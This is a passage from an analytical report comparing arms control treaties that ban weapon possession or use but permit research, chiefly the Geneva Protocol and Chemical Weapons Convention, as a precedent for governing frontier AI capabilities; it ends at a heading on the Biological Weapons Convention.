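# Arms control that bans deployment but permits research, and what it implies for frontier AI

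## What does it mean to ban deployment but permit research?

Arms control is restraint that states accept, usually by treaty, on the weapons they build, keep or use. Many arms control treaties ban using, deploying or owning a weapon but allow the research behind it. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers, landmines, cluster munitions, missile defences and weapons in orbit all do this to some degree. The same approach could also apply to the dangerous capabilities of frontier AI models (the most capable general AI models of their time), although software moves from research to use much faster than a shell or a missile does.

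How much such a treaty restrains anyone depends on where it draws the line between permitted and banned activities, and definitions of arms control differ on whether research can be restricted. Hedley Bull's classic definition, which Project Ploughshares repeats in *Regulating new tools of warfare*, covers the level of armaments and "their character, deployment or use" but does not mention research. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, include research along with development, production, fielding and employment in war.

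### The stages of a weapon's life

Suppose a chemist working on pesticides notices that one family of compounds attacks an enzyme that human nerves need, and works out which member of the family would be deadliest to people. This is research, because it produces knowledge and nobody has built anything for use. Development begins when engineers try to make a weapon from the compound. They find an additive that keeps the liquid from decaying in storage and design a shell that bursts without burning its contents. During testing, a crew fires prototype shells on a range and measures the cloud. Testing is part of development, but it has its own column in the table below because some treaties single it out.

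Production is filling shells by the thousand in a factory, and stockpiling is keeping them in an army depot. Transfer is the government selling some of them to an ally. Deployment is moving the shells from the depot to artillery units that have the training and orders to fire them at short notice. Use is firing them at an enemy.

A treaty can act at any stage of this sequence. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, sorts agreements by the stage at which they act. Non-proliferation regimes act earliest, by trying to prevent access to the underlying technology. Bans such as the one on landmines allow access to the technology but forbid making or keeping the weapon. Limitation treaties allow production up to a cap, and other agreements regulate only what armies do in war. For the weapons compared here, the most important distinction is between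 use-only bans and possession bans. A use-only ban forbids using a weapon, and sometimes transferring it, but not making or holding it. A possession ban also forbids developing, producing and stockpiling it.

### What eight agreements forbid

In the table, "yes" means the text forbids the stage by name or in plain words. "Implied" means a party could not reach the stage without breaking another clause. "Part" means the ban covers only some systems or places. "No" means the text does not prohibit the stage.

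| Agreement | Research | Development | Testing | Production | Stockpiling | Transfer | Deployment | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | no | no | part | no | no | no | part | no |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | no | yes | implied | yes | yes | yes | implied | implied |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | no | part | part | no | part | yes | part | no |
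| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | no | yes | implied | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Landmine convention, 1997 | no | yes | implied | yes | yes | yes | implied | yes |
| Cluster munitions convention, 2008 | no | yes | implied | yes | yes | yes | implied | yes |

None of the eight agreements forbids research as such, but most of the weapon bans forbid making the banned weapon, holding it, or both. Only the Geneva Protocol and the laser protocol leave both lawful.

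The parties to the Geneva Protocol (1925) agreed not to use gas or germ weapons in war, but only "as between themselves". Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that this wording made it a contract: a party attacked with gas could respond with gas, and the ban did not protect an enemy that had not signed. Parties could also stockpile these weapons. The laser protocol forbids use and transfer, but the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that it doesn't prevent development or stockpiling and has no provision for parties to verify one another's compliance.

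The biological, chemical, landmine and cluster munitions conventions all explicitly forbid development, along with production, stockpiling and transfer. They leave weapons scientists less freedom than the "no" in the research column suggests. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, reproduced by the U.S. Department of State in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ...*, bars parties from producing or retaining germs or toxins without a peaceful justification. A laboratory that grows a pathogen to arm a bomb has therefore already broken the convention, even if its director calls the work research. Studies with a medical or protective aim remain lawful. Work that never involves a forbidden agent is probably lawful too, but this is uncertain because the convention does not define "develop".

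The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty come closer to simply banning deployment while permitting research. In the ABM Treaty, formally a *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972), each side promised not to deploy a defence of its whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could keep two sites with up to a hundred launchers apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Article IV exempted systems used for development or testing at agreed ranges, where each side could have up to fifteen launchers in total. Under Article V, however, the parties could not "develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The treaty therefore limited the deployment of fixed systems but banned even the development of the others. It did not define "develop", and American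 lawyers later disputed the word's meaning.

The Outer Space Treaty mainly restricts where countries may put weapons. Its parties may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit, install them on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way. They also may not test weapons of any type on celestial bodies. The treaty does not limit how many warheads a nuclear power may build on Earth.

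### Dual use and the general-purpose criterion

A technology is dual-use when it serves both military and civilian ends. Diplomats faced this problem in May 1925, when the American senator Theodore Burton asked a Geneva conference on the arms trade to ban the export of war gases. The Trench's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) recounts what followed. A technical committee asked scientists what such a ban would cover. André Mayer of the Collège de France said that most of the substances were common industrial goods, and that there was "very little difference" between making medicines and making war gases. The committee decided that a trade ban was impracticable in most cases. Its rapporteur added that a ban would also put countries without a chemical industry at the mercy of countries with one. The delegates instead settled on the Geneva Protocol, which bans only use, partly because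 they could find no workable way to restrict the trade.

Later negotiators adopted the general-purpose criterion, a rule that defines what is forbidden by purpose and quantity rather than by a list of substances or designs. The Biological Weapons Convention bars agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective, medical or other peaceful purposes. A vaccine maker can keep a small anthrax culture, but it would have no peaceful reason to hold a tonne of dried spores. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same idea to chemicals, so it allows chlorine for treating water but not for filling shells.

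The great advantage of the criterion is that it covers agents nobody has discovered yet. Definitions based on design tend to miss what their drafters did not anticipate. Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas released from projectiles, but Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, used canisters and so was technically allowed, as Lamberth and Scharre note. The laser protocol uses part of the criterion's approach. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, whether as their only combat function or as one of several, and sets no limit on power. Doswald-Beck (1996), who followed the negotiations for the Red Cross, reports in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that no delegate suggested describing the weapon by its technical characteristics.

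A ban that depends on purpose requires someone to judge intent. Under the ABM Treaty, each side could count the other's launchers in satellite images, but an inspector looking at a fermenter has to work out what its owner plans to use it for, which the owner may not have decided.

### Reconstitution time

Permitted work matters for security mainly because it affects how quickly a state could deploy the banned weapon if it changed its mind. Reconstitution time is how long it takes to get from lawful research, or from lawful exit from the treaty, to a weapon ready for use.

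The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, so a state with full depots could begin using them as soon as it moved shells to the guns. A possession ban removes the depots and filling plants, so the state has to rebuild them first, and how long that takes depends on how much its civilian industry can help. The Trench quotes a warning from the 1925 debate by Enrique Zanetti, a chemist at Columbia University, that chemical factories could switch to war production "almost overnight". Zanetti was speaking of the chemicals, and an army starting from nothing would also have needed shells, a way to fill them, and crews who could handle the chemicals safely. His phrase is therefore better taken as a lower bound on the time needed than as an estimate.

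Legal notice periods add little delay. A party may leave the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice and could leave the ABM Treaty on six months' notice. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 and withdrew on 13 June 2002. A government can continue any research the treaty allows during the notice period, and it can start that research before giving notice.

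A ban still has value when reconstitution time is short, but each party has to watch the others more closely and has a reason to stay ready to deploy quickly.

### Why negotiators leave research alone

The issue of banning weapons research arose soon after the First World War. In 1920 Britain asked the military advisers of the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, what could be done about poison gas. They replied that banning laboratory research was out of the question. Two years later a subcommittee of the Washington Naval Conference agreed, in a memorandum Zanders quotes, that research into new war gases "cannot be prohibited, restricted or supervised".

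One reason to permit research is its civilian value. Bacteriology produces vaccines, and no government would have given those up to get rid of germ weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention encourages peaceful research by giving its parties a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of materials and information for peaceful purposes.

Another reason to permit research is defence. The president of the League's advisory commission wanted research on gas to continue so that armies could protect themselves if an enemy used it illegally. When President Nixon renounced biological warfare in 1969, he likewise confined the American programme to defensive research such as immunization. But anyone testing a mask needs some of the gas, and learning how an agent gets through a filter could also help an attacker. In 1921 Lord Robert Cecil, a British architect of the League, proposed asking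 scientists to publish their work on war gases, because he thought nobody would bother to use a weapon that everyone understood. The League's committee on intellectual cooperation replied that it knew of no way to get scientists to do so.

A ban on research is also hard to inspect, because laboratories are small and numerous, and a weapons laboratory looks much like any other from the outside. States also dislike being watched. Lamberth and Scharre cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the transparency that proves a state's compliance can also reveal its weaknesses to a rival. That worry can block even a ban on production, let alone one on research. At the laser negotiations in 1995, ten states wanted to forbid production, but four objected that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. Doswald-Beck reports that the chairman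 agreed the checks would have to be intrusive, and the production ban was dropped.

Finally, nobody can destroy knowledge. The Biological Weapons Convention gave its parties nine months to destroy or convert their agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery, but that list could not include what their microbiologists knew. The victors of the First World War had faced the same problem. In the Treaty of Versailles they forbade Germany to make or possess chemical weapons, but they could not erase its knowledge of how to make them, so they also required it to disclose how it had made the ones it used in the war.

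Some of this deserves suspicion. The League's advisers were military officers who, in Zanders's judgement, had at best a minimal interest in restricting weapons. The Washington subcommittee that declared research beyond control also thought, by a majority, that limits on manufacturing war gases were impracticable, and it saw no way to limit their use against enemy troops. Yet within a month, the five main powers at the conference had signed a treaty forbidding that use. The treaty never took effect because France objected to its clauses on submarines, but the Geneva Protocol adopted its language, and the Chemical Weapons Convention eventually put manufacture under inspection as well. So when the officers called controls impossible in 1922, it was partly because they did not want to try. It is harder to say whether that is also true of research, since none of the eight treaties has tried to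 control it. The argument that knowledge cannot be destroyed remains the strongest, because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness.

### When a ban counts as having held

We count a ban as having held if its parties complied with it, or if violations stayed rare and other states treated them as violations. CNAS similarly counts arms control as successful when it restrains what states do, and accepts that few agreements are followed perfectly. Other states' reactions matter because a rule can still shape what they do after one outcast government breaks it and is widely condemned. If states break a rule and nobody objects, the rule has stopped working, whatever its legal status.

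A ban should be judged only by what it forbids. A state that stockpiled gas in the 1930s did not violate the Geneva Protocol, and a state that leaves a treaty after giving proper notice has ended the ban without breaking it. How long a ban lasted is therefore a separate question from whether parties complied while it was in force. Which states join also matters. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom CNAS quotes, argues that a ban is hardly successful if most of the world has ratified it but the states that make or use the weapon have not.

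Passing this test is still weaker evidence than it looks, because a ban can hold without having had any effect. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. Armies tend not to use such weapons anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon few armies want has a 95 per cent chance of going unused for thirty years without a ban, and a 99 per cent chance with an effective one. Thirty years without use then favour the view that the ban works by only 99 to 95. If armies do want the weapon, and its chance of going unused is 20 per cent without a ban and 99 per cent with an effective one, the same thirty years favour that view by about five to one.

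Poison gas is a better test than most weapons of whether a ban works, because it has some military value even when it kills nobody. It forces the enemy to fight in masks, which CNAS says slow troops down and spoil their aim. During the Second World War, President Roosevelt declared that the United States would not use chemical weapons unless its enemies used them first. The restraint that followed could be explained by the Geneva Protocol, but also by both sides' fear of retaliation. A ban is easier to credit when a government gives up something it wanted and could have kept, for instance by cancelling a weapon it was about to buy or destroying stocks its own officers wanted to keep.

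## What changed for chemical weapons when a ban on use became a ban on possession?

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of poison gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, also bans possession. Both treaties cover the same weapon and many of the same states, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether a ban works better when it covers stages closer to research.

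### The Hague declaration and Ypres

The first modern rule on gas was narrower than a full ban on use or a ban on possession. In 1899, the powers meeting at The Hague agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, held in the archive of the International Committee of the Red Cross, applied only in wars among the signatories and lapsed once a non-signatory joined the fighting.

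German officers exploited the wording within months of the outbreak of the First World War. In October 1914 their gunners fired shells at Neuve-Chapelle that held shrapnel as well as an irritant powder, so spreading gas was not the shells' only object. The attack at Ypres on 22 April 1915 used cylinders instead of shells. Troops opened nearly 6,000 of them along about six kilometres of front, and the wind carried some 150 tonnes of chlorine into the French lines. Wartime reports gave a death toll of 5,000, but most later historians estimate closer to 1,000.

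The Allies replied that Germany had broken a broader rule against poison in the Hague regulations of 1907. By 1916 both sides were firing lethal gas shells, which broke the declaration on any reading, so better drafting would probably not have saved it. By the armistice the armies had used more than 100,000 tonnes of gas, which killed about 90,000 people and injured over a million.

### The Geneva Protocol and the right to retaliate

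The Geneva Protocol fixed the wording problem by covering poisonous gases however an army delivers them, but it did not stop governments from preparing to use them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared before ratifying that the agreement would no longer bind them if another country broke it, as Lamberth and Scharre recount, and many later parties attached similar reservations. Retaliating in kind requires gas, so the reservations gave any cautious military a reason to keep a stockpile. The United States and Japan both signed in 1925, but Japan did not ratify until 1970 and the United States until 1975.

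Between parties with such reservations, the Protocol was in effect a promise not to use chemical weapons first. Whether that promise restrained anyone depended a good deal on what chemical weapons the other side had stockpiled.

### The nerve agents Germany made and did not use

The most dangerous chemical weapons of the twentieth century came out of ordinary pesticide research. In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist looking for insecticides at the German company IG Farben, made the compound later known as tabun and found that traces of it made people ill. A 1935 decree required German inventors to report anything of military interest, and the army took over the work and classified it. In 1938 Schrader's group found sarin, which is deadlier.

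None of this violated the Geneva Protocol, which Germany had ratified in 1929. (The Treaty of Versailles did forbid Germany to make such weapons, but by then Hitler was openly ignoring its military clauses.) The Protocol banned only use, so it did not prohibit production or stockpiling either. A factory at Dyhernfurth in Silesia began producing tabun in 1942, less than six years after its accidental discovery in a laboratory, and had made about 12,000 tonnes by early 1945, when the Red Army approached. Germany's enemies had no nerve agents and did not know that Germany had them.

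Germany then fired none of it in battle. The law seems to have had little to do with that. In 1943 Otto Ambros, an IG Farben director, told Hitler that the Allies could probably make tabun too, since much of the underlying chemistry had been published, and that they could make more of it. He was wrong about what they had, but the belief was enough to deter Germany. Germany also had reasons to fear the older gases. Its army still depended on horses, and by 1943 Allied bombers could reach its cities in great numbers. Churchill and Roosevelt had both threatened to retaliate with gas if Germany used it.

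The threat required the Allies to keep gas near the front. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the harbour at Bari, Italy, and sank the *John Harvey*, an American ship secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in case Germany started a gas war. More than 600 servicemen and sailors needed hospital treatment and 83 died, as did an unknown number of townspeople. Possessing gas caused these casualties, even though neither side used it in that theatre.

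Despite restraint on the battlefield, the SS killed well over a million people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers. The Protocol covered only use in war between its parties, and the victims could not retaliate.

### Who used gas anyway

The governments that did use gas between 1925 and 1997 chose opponents who could not answer in kind.

Italy had ratified the Protocol in 1928, and Ethiopia joined in 1935. Italy invaded Ethiopia that year, and its aircraft dropped and sprayed probably 300 to 500 tonnes of mustard gas on soldiers and villagers who mostly had no masks and often no shoes. The common estimate of 15,000 casualties rests on thin evidence. Italy argued that it was retaliating for the killing of a captured airman. In June 1936 Emperor Haile Selassie described the attacks to the League of Nations, and in July the League dropped the economic sanctions it had imposed over the invasion.

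Japan used tear gas, vomiting agents and mustard gas in China from 1937. It had not ratified the Protocol, so it did not violate it. Chinese counts reach about 2,000 attacks and 80,000 casualties, including perhaps 10,000 deaths. Japan did not use gas on anything like that scale against American troops, who had plenty of gas of their own. Egypt, a party to the Protocol since 1928, dropped gas bombs in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s.

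Iraq's gas campaign was the largest since the First World War. Iraq later declared that it had used about 1,800 tonnes of mustard gas, 140 tonnes of tabun and more than 600 tonnes of sarin between 1983 and 1988, mostly against Iran. Both countries were parties to the Protocol. Iranian authorities estimated that tens of thousands of people were injured. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft also gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, inside Iraq, killing between 3,000 and 5,000 people. UN investigators had confirmed the use of gas in 1984, and the Security Council condemned it in 1986 but imposed no penalty.

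By the earlier test, the Protocol held in Europe from 1939 to 1945 and failed in Ethiopia and Iran. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of violations of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that compliance depended on reciprocity. The record on gas fits that finding well, since the same law applied to Britain and Ethiopia but only Britain had a stockpile.

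### What the 1993 convention forbids and allows

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced in full in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Obligations*, removes the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. It binds each party "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use them. It also bans military preparations to use them and helping others do any of these things. Parties must destroy the weapons they hold, the weapons they have left in other countries, and their chemical weapons factories.

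Article II then defines a chemical weapon, in the text that the OPCW publishes. The OPCW is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the inspectorate in The Hague that runs the convention. The definition uses the general-purpose criterion, and four groups of purposes count as permitted:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
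- military purposes that do not rely on poisoning people
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The ban on possession therefore explicitly permits research. A chemist may make a nerve agent to study it, provided the purpose is real and the quantity is small.

The convention also has three lists, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors visit. What is illegal depends on purpose, not on the schedules. UK government guidance on inspections (2016) describes Schedule 1 as chemicals that states have made or used as weapons and that have little or no other use. It includes sarin, tabun, and the natural poisons ricin and saxitoxin.

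For Schedule 1 chemicals, the drafters limited quantity as well as purpose. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state may hold at most one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may acquire at most one tonne a year. Below that limit, smaller quantities are subject to lighter rules.

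| Where the work happens | Purpose | Yearly production | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per state | any of the four | within the national tonne | state approval, declarations, inspections, monitoring instruments |
| One further facility | protective | up to 10 kg | state approval, declarations, inspections, monitoring instruments |
| Other approved facilities | research, medical, pharmaceutical | over 100 g, up to 10 kg each | state approval, declarations, inspections, monitoring instruments |
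| Laboratories | research, medical, pharmaceutical | under 100 g each | no declarations or inspections |

The national allowance of one tonne of nerve agent is very little for an army, though it would be a lot for a murderer. Iraq used about 2,500 tonnes of gas against Iran and the Kurds. The drafters seem to have looked for an amount large enough to test masks and antidotes with but too small to fight with.

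The laboratory exemption is the closest the convention comes to leaving research alone in practice as well as in law. A university group can make a few grams of a Schedule 1 chemical to study an antidote without telling inspectors. Protective work is not exempt at any quantity, presumably because a defence laboratory studying how nerve agents get through a filter looks most like one preparing to use them. The 100-gram limit applies to each laboratory separately, and inspectors do not add up the amounts across laboratories, so the national ceiling depends partly on governments counting honestly.

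### Declarations and inspections

A state that wants to open a new Schedule 1 facility must send the OPCW its precise location and a detailed technical description at least 180 days before work begins. After that, it reports every year what it made, used and stored, and before each year starts, what it expects to make. It may send these chemicals only to another party, normally with 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on.

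The inspectors also visit ordinary industrial sites, because a factory that makes pesticides or plastics may handle chemicals one or two steps away from a weapon. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. Eleven were at Schedule 1 facilities and 130 were at plants that make chemicals not on any schedule. The inspectorate planned 210 inspections for 2026, though the director-general warned that travel costs and restrictions in some countries might prevent that.

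The American Chemical Society describes routine inspections as cooperative events at which the team checks a declaration. Between 1997 and mid-2014, inspectors visited about 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. A government hiding a weapons plant would leave it out of the declaration, so routine inspectors would not visit it.

For that case, the convention lets any party request a challenge inspection of a site in another party's territory. According to *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, a study in a law journal, the inspection must go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing board, reject it. On paper this is one of the strongest verification rights in any arms control treaty, but nobody used it in the convention's first quarter-century. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues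 that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the attack on Douma in April 2018, which killed about 43 people and injured more than 500. They launched air strikes instead. States are probably reluctant partly because one that demands an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish and may face a demand in return.

### The end of the declared stockpiles

Eight states declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes of agent, the great majority of it held by Russia and the United States. The convention gave them ten years to destroy their stockpiles, with a possible five-year extension. Uzumcu (2024), who headed the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, recalls that the final deadline was in 2012 and that there was no legal basis for changing it. After long and sometimes fierce debate, the parties let the big possessors continue destruction past the deadline under extra transparency.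 Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, after which OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) reported that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed.

Other states reasonably treated the delay as lateness rather than cheating, since inspectors were watching the destruction throughout. The United States also spent about 40 billion dollars destroying its chemical weapons, which it would not have done if it planned to keep them.

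Japan is still clearing up the weapons it left in China. By the end of January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of 174,417 declared items.

### Syria

Syria is the worst case in the convention's record. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killing several hundred people by the lowest estimates and about 1,400 by the American one. Syria joined the convention weeks later, under Russian and American pressure and to avert air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships had removed from the country by mid-2014.

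Syria then went on gassing people, often with chlorine, a common industrial chemical that it could lawfully own. nonproliferation-elearning.eu's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* concludes that a regime can give up its sarin and mustard gas under supervision and still wage chemical war with what industry sells. Syria had also kept some of its sarin, and sarin was used again in attacks in 2017. In their fifth report assigning responsibility, published in January 2026, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

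Other states did treat all this as a violation, but they acted slowly. In 2018 they set up a team to name the attackers, and in 2021, seven years after the chlorine attacks began, they suspended Syria's voting rights. The Trench's *Remarks at the CWCC webinar on ‘Reinforcing the Norm Against Chemical Weapons’* describes the suspension vote as the latest in a series of steps against a state that was a party to the convention.

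The fall of the Assad government in December 2024 showed how much had stayed hidden. By March 2026 inspectors had resolved only 7 of the 26 open questions about Syria's declarations, and more than 100 places may have had some part in the programme. When inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, they learned that someone had removed them a month earlier, reportedly for scrap. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that a search in May, with the new government's help, found 42 undeclared aerial bombs, which Syria destroyed in August. The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July, on a proposal that 66 states co-sponsored (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*, 2026).

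Syria kept chemical bombs for about eleven years while under closer inspection than any other government. But the convention still removed most of the stockpile Syria had declared, and later attacks were smaller than the one at Ghouta.

### Novichok and the unlisted poisons

From the 1970s to the early 1990s, Soviet chemists secretly developed a new group of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, while their diplomats were negotiating the convention. The Geneva Protocol did not forbid this work. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, made it public in 1992, and Russian prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets. Russia signed the convention in January 1993 and never declared the agents.

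In March 2018 somebody used one of them in Salisbury, England, on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. He, his daughter and a police officer were poisoned but survived. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denies responsibility, and Western governments expelled more than a hundred Russian diplomats.

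The attack was illegal even though the agent was on no schedule, because Article II covers any chemical used to poison people. The schedules did matter for inspection, since no laboratory had to report making the agent. In 2019, 27 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure, the parties, including Russia, added three families of chemicals and one individual compound to Schedule 1, most of them Novichok-type agents. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022) notes that this was the first change to the schedules since the convention took effect.

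A list of controlled chemicals will probably always lag behind what chemists can make. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been killed with epibatidine, a poison found in a South American frog. Medical chemists began making it in the 1990s, hoping to find a painkiller, but gave up because a useful dose was too close to a dangerous one. The OPCW's director-general replied that using any toxic chemical to kill is chemical weapons use, whatever the chemical's origin. Lawful medical research seems to have supplied the poison for a murder, and it is hard to see how a treaty could have prevented that without also stopping much of pharmacology.

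### Tear gas and drugs that act on the brain

The permission for law enforcement has caused more trouble than the permission for research. The convention lets police use riot control agents such as CS, the usual tear gas, on crowds, but forbids armies to use them "as a method of warfare". American troops in Vietnam had used tear gas to drive soldiers out of tunnels and bunkers into the open, where other weapons could kill them. Soldiers under attack also can't tell at first which gas is being used, and may retaliate with a deadlier one. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that French tear gas grenades early in the First World War may have helped prompt Germany's use of gas.

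Drugs that act on the central nervous system raised the same problem in law enforcement. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs, which are powerful anaesthetics, into a Moscow theatre where Chechen gunmen held some 800 hostages. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. Russia called it law enforcement. In December 2021 the parties voted, over Russia's opposition, that using such drugs as an aerosol is not consistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Because Article II defines chemical weapons by purpose, the decision also applies to development and storage. A fentanyl spray developed or stored for police to use on people counts as a chemical weapon. Hospitals may still stock the drug, and researchers may still study it.

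The rule on tear gas is close to breaking in Ukraine. The inspectorate's first report on samples from the front, OPCW (2024), found the tear gas CS in samples from an incident near the village of Illinka on 20 September 2024. In February 2025, OPCW (2025) reported that all the grenades Ukraine had collected from two positions contained CS or related compounds. That June, OPCW (2025) laboratories found CS again in grenades, soil and vegetation. Ukraine traces the grenades to Russian factories. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters dispatch, reports Ukraine's count of more than 14,000 Russian uses of riot control agents and other toxic chemicals since 2022. It also cites Western intelligence findings that Russian troops use the gas to force Ukrainians out of trenches and then shoot them. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin,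 a choking agent from the First World War.

Russia denies all this and accuses Ukraine of doing the same. In July 2025 it asked for an OPCW visit of its own, and according to Fenin (2026), in *Следствие везли*, it hopes for one in 2027. The laboratories have confirmed what was in the samples, but the total is Ukraine's own count. Even if the true number is a tenth of that, violations are not rare.

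The reaction has been weak. On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. That month Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the Executive Council, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). The OPCW cannot formally name the culprit, because its members gave it a standing mandate to identify attackers only for Syria. It also cannot act on its own initiative over allegations of gas attacks in Sudan's civil war.

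### Did reaching further back make the difference?

The number of governments that have used poison gas in war does not show that the ban on possession prevented use any better than the ban on use alone. Between 1925 and 1997 at least four governments used it (Italy, Japan, Egypt and Iraq), or about one every eighteen years. At that rate one would expect one or two more in the 29 years since, and there has been one, Syria, or two if Russia is counted.

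No state party is known to have fought with nerve agent or mustard gas on anything near the scale of Iraq, which used thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons over five years. The worst chemical attack of the Syrian war came before Syria joined the treaty, and the attacks afterwards mostly involved a few bombs or cylinders each. The lethal poisonings linked to Russia killed individuals. The law is one possible explanation for the disappearance of large arsenals and the campaigns they made possible, but there are others.

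Gas was of little use to modern armies with masks and precise munitions. That may well explain why they gave it up without much resistance, and it certainly made the convention easier to sign. But gas was useful enough to Iraq, and later to Syria, because their targets had little protection. Low military value would also have given states no reason to let foreign inspectors into thousands of civilian factories.

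The end of the Cold War is a stronger alternative explanation for why countries destroyed their stockpiles. In 1985 Congress ordered the destruction of America's older chemical weapons, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. So most of the 72,000 tonnes might have been destroyed without the convention. But the end of the Cold War doesn't explain as well why each side destroyed its last 5,000 tonnes, or why India gave up a stockpile that it declared only when it joined the convention. The explanation is weakest for South Korea, which is widely understood to have destroyed its stock by 2008, even though North Korea probably holds thousands of tonnes and has never joined. Taking that kind of risk makes a ban credible, although South Korea could also count on American protection.

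The effects of inspection are harder to separate from those of the possession ban, because each depends on the other. Under the Geneva Protocol, there was nothing to inspect until somebody had used gas. Once possession became illegal, a hidden chemical bomb was itself evidence of a violation. The biological weapons ban has no inspectors, so it is a better test of what a possession ban does alone.

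The convention also allows a comparison between chemicals over the same period, with the same members and inspectorate. For sarin and mustard gas, it is a real possession ban, since a state can lawfully keep only very small amounts of sarin and has no peaceful reason to fill shells with mustard gas. For chlorine and tear gas, it is close to a use-only ban, because any state may own tonnes of either and its intention is invisible until it attacks. The most frequent violations since 1997, by Syria with chlorine and, on Ukraine's evidence, by Russia with tear gas, have involved chemicals that governments could still own. After Syria lost most of its sarin, it turned largely to chlorine, although it was plainly still willing to use both.

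This comparison is also flawed, because tear gas is far less deadly than sarin, and chlorine somewhat less, so a government may expect milder punishment for using them. That must explain some of the difference between the two groups of chemicals. But Syria risked air strikes over chlorine as well as sarin, and kept using chlorine, so fear of punishment can't be the whole explanation. It seems more likely than not that extending the ban to possession also helped reduce use, by making an arsenal slow to acquire and hard to hide.

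The ban on possession worked without restricting research. Under the Geneva Protocol, Germany could lawfully turn Schrader's discovery into 12,000 tonnes of tabun. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that made a similar discovery could lawfully produce only a few kilograms in a declared laboratory. Anything beyond that would require a plant, a filling line and depots, all of which would be illegal and could be noticed. The protection is weakest where a user needs very little of the poison, as in Salisbury, or where civilian industry already makes it by the tonne, as with chlorine, for which reconstitution takes roughly as long as loading a cylinder onto a helicopter.

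## Why does the biological weapons ban not mention research, and what followed?

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans possession but has no inspectors, took effect in March 1975, and Kiribati became its 189th state party in May 2025 (Lele, 2025, *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*).

### The word the drafters dropped

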